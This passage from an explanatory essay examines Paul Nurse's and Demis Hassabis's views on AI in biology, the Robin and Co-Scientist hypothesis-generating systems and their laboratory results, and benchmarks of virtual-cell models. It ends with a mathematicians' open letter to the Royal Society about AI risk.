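The case for being satisfied with prediction is stronger in medicine. Doctors used aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Predicted structures are already useful in the search for drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites earlier studies in which searches using AlphaFold 2 predictions found about as many new ligands, of similar quality, as searches using measured structures. Isomorphic Labs says that understanding structures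 was not enough for drug discovery on a computer, but it has responded with more prediction.

However, drugs often stop working because their targets change. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug, blocks a kinase by sitting in its ATP pocket, and a change to one amino acid there can keep it out. A system that still placed the drug in the altered pocket, as AlphaFold 3 often did in Masters and colleagues' tests, would mislead doctors just when they needed to change the treatment. Doctors need predictions that stay accurate when the protein changes, even if they don't need a complete explanation of the cancer. Capturing more of the physics is one way to get such predictions.

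Hassabis doesn't seem content with prediction alone either. At the Royal Society in 2026, he said that commercial pressure had put the engineering of AI systems ahead of the science, and that he would like more time to understand them instead of treating them as black boxes. He and Nurse both want to understand the cell, and they have no known public disagreement about what that means. They may differ on whether the explanation has to be simple enough for a person to follow. In his 2021 essay, Nurse assumes that it does, since he wants students to learn that biology has ideas worth talking about. Hassabis's phrase about a description language leaves the question open.

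## Can AI supply the ideas, or model a whole cell?

At the May 2026 discussion, Nurse said the next step was a "connected loop" in which AI helps at every stage of research. Two systems that attempt much of this had appeared in *Nature* the week before: Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Adam Smith, who chaired the discussion, mentioned two new papers without naming them, but he almost certainly meant the papers on these systems, which Nature Asia announced together. Both systems consist of several agents, which are copies of an LLM with different instructions and tools. They offer a way to check much of what Nurse said that evening about reading, bench work and creativity.

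### How Robin works

Robin starts from the name of a disease, and Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin went through 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, with a laboratory test for each. An LLM then ranked these proposals by comparing them two at a time. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that keeps the retina healthy by engulfing the worn-out material that light-sensing cells shed. Robin proposed looking for drugs that would make the epithelial cells engulf more of this material.

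Robin then reviewed about 400 papers and suggested 30 existing drugs. The researchers tested the top five on cells in a dish, using flow cytometry, which measures cells one by one as they pass through a laser beam. They gave the results back to Robin, whose analysis agent writes its own code. The agent can analyse the same data ten times and look for a consensus, because choices such as which particles to discard as debris affect the answer.

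A compound called Y-27632 increased the engulfing. Robin suggested measuring which genes became more active in the treated cells, and one of them was *ABCA1*, which makes a pump that removes fats from the cell. In a second round the researchers tested ten more of Robin's suggestions. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

### Images, papers and pipettes

Nurse says in the transcript *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* that his laboratory now analyses images in minutes instead of days. He doesn't name the software or the experiment, but the claim is easy to believe. To measure the length of dividing yeast cells, researchers used to outline hundreds of them by hand. Free programs such as Cellpose, released in 2020, can now draw the outlines.

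Robin's results are a reason to check such measurements as well as speed them up. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a person's analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both showed that the drug worked, but anyone deciding whether to take it further would want to know which figure was right. The data came from flow cytometry rather than images, but software has to identify what counts as a cell in both.

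Nurse thinks LLMs produce boring literature surveys. This fits his 2021 complaint that research talks were full of data and short of ideas, since a survey that only lists findings has the same problem.

Robin got more out of the literature than that. Ghareeb and colleagues traced its choice of Y-27632 to a single paper, which had found that the compound helped sluggish retinal cells from human donors to engulf more. A biologist skimming 400 papers could easily have missed it. But an LLM can only survey the work it has access to. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, say that their system relies on open-access papers, so it can miss important work behind paywalls. It also has access to few negative results, so a biologist who relied on it might repeat an experiment that other laboratories had tried and dropped without publishing the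 result.

Nurse was keenest on automating the bench work. He called research in a wet lab "enormously boring", because most of the time is spent moving small volumes of liquid, and said robots should do it. The Crick has central technical facilities, but he said they were not yet as well integrated as he would like. Smith suggested that pipetting can be a good time to think. Nurse replied that in the 1970s, when he found *wee1*, he had time to think at the microscope. He said scientists can lose that time to getting complicated technology to work, but robots might free it up again.

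Robots have done this kind of work for years. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot that proposed which genes in baker's yeast code for certain enzymes, then grew yeast strains to test its proposals. But Adam was built around one type of experiment. Robin and Co-Scientist address a much wider range of questions, and people did all the bench work for them. Robin outlines an experiment but doesn't write a protocol that someone could follow step by step. It suggested feeding the retinal cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. Laboratories make many such substitutions, and a robot would need to be able to make them too.

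### Are language models creative?

Nurse said that LLMs "are not creative". He accepted that they might push a scientist in particular directions, but he wanted the human mind to stay involved. He was excited by the prospect of working with the machine to generate creative thought.

Hassabis agreed with him. He said that setting hypotheses and choosing the right problem and question were much harder than finding the solution, and that current AI systems couldn't do this. This was surprising because *Nature* had published the Co-Scientist paper, which he co-wrote, a week earlier, and the system is designed to generate hypotheses. He may have meant that it cannot identify which hypotheses are worth having.

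A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. Some of the system's agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in a tournament of simulated debates and rates them as chess players are rated, and another agent tries to improve them. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer the system ran. But an LLM judges the debates, so a high rating doesn't mean a hypothesis is true.

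Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came out best, with an average place of 2.36, but that is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

The laboratory tests are more informative. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30 suggestions, and three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. There was already some evidence for all three. One, binimetinib, had been tested in a trial of patients with advanced leukaemia, where it had little effect on its own. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in the illness.

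The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It had half its maximum effect on one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar. The same effect on the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison took 180 nanomolar, 18 times as much. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would harm the comparison cells before it harmed those.

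Co-Scientist also suggested three targets for treating liver fibrosis, or scarring. Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells, and one of those drugs is already used to treat cancer.

Co-Scientist's most interesting hypothesis explained how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread to many species of bacteria. The pieces of DNA use tails from a variety of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and this widens the range of species they can enter. Microbiologists at Imperial College London had already worked this out but not yet published it. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis was the same as theirs.

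This is the kind of mechanism Nurse cares about, not just a match between a drug and a disease. However, the Imperial group had already reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA take phage tails, so Co-Scientist could start from part of the answer. Experts had also chosen its question, which they knew was worth asking.

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) called the hypotheses in the two *Nature* papers "largely straightforward", since most of them proposed that a certain drug would work for a certain disease. FutureHouse itself said ripasudil was not yet a "move-37" moment, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. Move 37 was played by DeepMind's AlphaGo program in a 2016 game of Go, and experts at first took it for a mistake. Robin later produced a less obvious idea. FutureHouse (2025)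 reports that it proposed making the retinal cells engulf more by altering their daily rhythm with an experimental drug, KL001, and that as far as the team knows, nobody had suggested this mechanism before. The drug worked in cells, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026).

Neither system has yet produced a treatment. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that results like Co-Scientist's show only that the system, with guidance from experts, generated candidates that then worked in laboratory cells. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites another AI project that has got further. It used AI to mine papers and other data and pick out a protein called TNIK as a drug target, and it reached Phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works in patients.

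Whether Nurse is right depends on what he means by "creative", which he doesn't define in the transcript. If it is enough to combine known facts into a new idea that survives a test, then LLMs have been creative, though not spectacularly. Many good ideas from human scientists are of this type. If creativity means seeing a worthwhile question that nobody has asked, these experiments provide little evidence either way, because people supplied the disease or the research goal each time. Robin did choose which mechanism to pursue, though, which is a small part of choosing the question. Co-Scientist's tests used Gemini 2.0, a model from around the start of 2025, so LLMs can probably do more now than those tests showed.

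Later in 2026, AI solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, as Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* recounts. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids. This makes it much harder to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. But mathematicians had chosen the problem decades earlier, and a computer can check a proof line by line, whereas biologists have to grow cells and observe what happens.

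### Joining up the data

Nurse's connected loop would need to combine data from different sources. He said biologists collect much of their data in non-uniform ways and need methods for connecting data of different types and lengths.

A yeast laboratory might have the DNA sequence of a mutant, a count of its RNA molecules (the working copies of its genes), and a film of it growing. The sequence is a string of letters that hardly changes. The RNA count is a list of several thousand numbers from one moment, and measuring it usually kills the cell. The film follows living cells for hours but may show only their shape. To connect the three, someone has to work out which moment in the film corresponds to the RNA count, even though the two come from different cells.

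AlphaFold had much less of this problem because the Protein Data Bank holds one kind of result, the positions of atoms, in a standard format.

Robin is evidence for Nurse's view. Its analysis agent handled both flow cytometry and RNA data, but Ghareeb and colleagues say that the agent relies heavily on experts to write its instructions. Gottweis and colleagues list reasoning over databases and several types of data as future work for Co-Scientist. Neither system had much trouble combining papers, which come in a form that LLMs are trained on, but combining the measurements themselves is hard.

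### The virtual cell

Hassabis told the audience that he and Nurse had been talking about virtual cells for 30 years. "We haven't got very far, but we will do soon", Nurse said.

One way to build a virtual cell is to write equations for everything the cell does, like the equation for Wee1 and Cdc25 but for thousands of molecules. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues did this for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, by linking 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA. But a human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and nobody has measured most of the rates that the equations would need.

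Many newer models learn from data instead. A typical one takes a cell's RNA counts and the name of a gene that a biologist plans to switch off or turn up, and predicts the RNA counts afterwards. If it worked well, biologists could save a great deal of effort by using it to choose the most promising pairs of genes to test. There are about 200 million possible pairs among 20,000 genes, far too many to test them all in the laboratory.

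In *Nature Methods* in 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. Five of the seven were foundation models, which had already been trained on RNA data from large numbers of cells. One test used human leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then used to predict the results for the other half.

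The simple method for this test was addition. Let Δ(A) be the change in the logarithm of some gene's RNA level when a biologist turns up gene A, and Δ(B) the change for gene B. The prediction for both together is

Δ(A, B) = Δ(A) + Δ(B).

If A and B each double the RNA on their own, the method predicts that together they will quadruple it. It uses no data on pairs, yet all seven deep-learning models made larger errors.

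Adding up the separate effects of two changes can never predict an interaction, where the two together do something their separate effects would not suggest, as with Nurse's *cdc25* and *wee1* mutants. The deep-learning models could have done better here, but they were no better at finding interactions than a method that always predicts no change from normal cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders also tested predictions of the effects of changing single genes that were missing from the training data. The deep-learning models didn't consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a guess that changing each new gene would have the average effect of changing the others. The linear model did best when it could use the results of changing genes in another type of cell. This suggests that building virtual cells requires more experiments in which biologists change something in the cell, and that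 observing many undisturbed cells is a poor substitute.

Later that year, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributed at least some of the poor results to the scoring. Changing one gene usually leaves most others about the same, so a score averaged over all of them can reward a model for predicting little change. When the scores gave more weight to the genes that did change, deep learning outperformed simple guesses such as the average. That is progress, but a model would have to do much more than beat the average to count as a virtual cell.

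The Arc Institute, a non-profit research institute in California, runs an annual competition for such models. In the first year, 2025, entrants had to predict what happens when biologists turn down particular genes in human stem cells. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Scientists Are Pursuing the Dream of a 'Virtual Cell'* that the institute announced its latest winners in November 2026. A model can beat the other entrants without being reliable enough for biologists to skip an experiment.

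Even a model that predicted RNA perfectly would miss much of what Nurse spent his career studying. For example, an RNA count doesn't show whether CDK carries the phosphate that holds back division. A virtual cell that could explain division would also have to include proteins, the changes enzymes make to them, and how fast those changes happen.

At the same event, Hassabis gave three conditions for a problem to suit his approach: a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator to produce more. Protein folding met all three. A cell has enough possible states, but no single measure shows whether a model of it is right, and the data are as uneven as Nurse described. "Soon" therefore seems reasonable for models that predict one kind of measurement well enough to help plan experiments, but optimistic for a model of the whole cell unless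 biologists collect much more of the right data.

### The mathematicians' letter

In September 2026 Nurse received an appeal about a separate matter, the danger AI might pose to humanity. Forty-two mathematicians, all Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, wrote to him as its President and urged the Society to declare the pace of AI development an "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* they said that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. The Society hosted a conference on mathematics and AI on 29 October, though Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted that this was what the signatories had in mind. Nurse is not known to have replied publicly, and his views on AI in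 the laboratory don't show what he thinks of the request.
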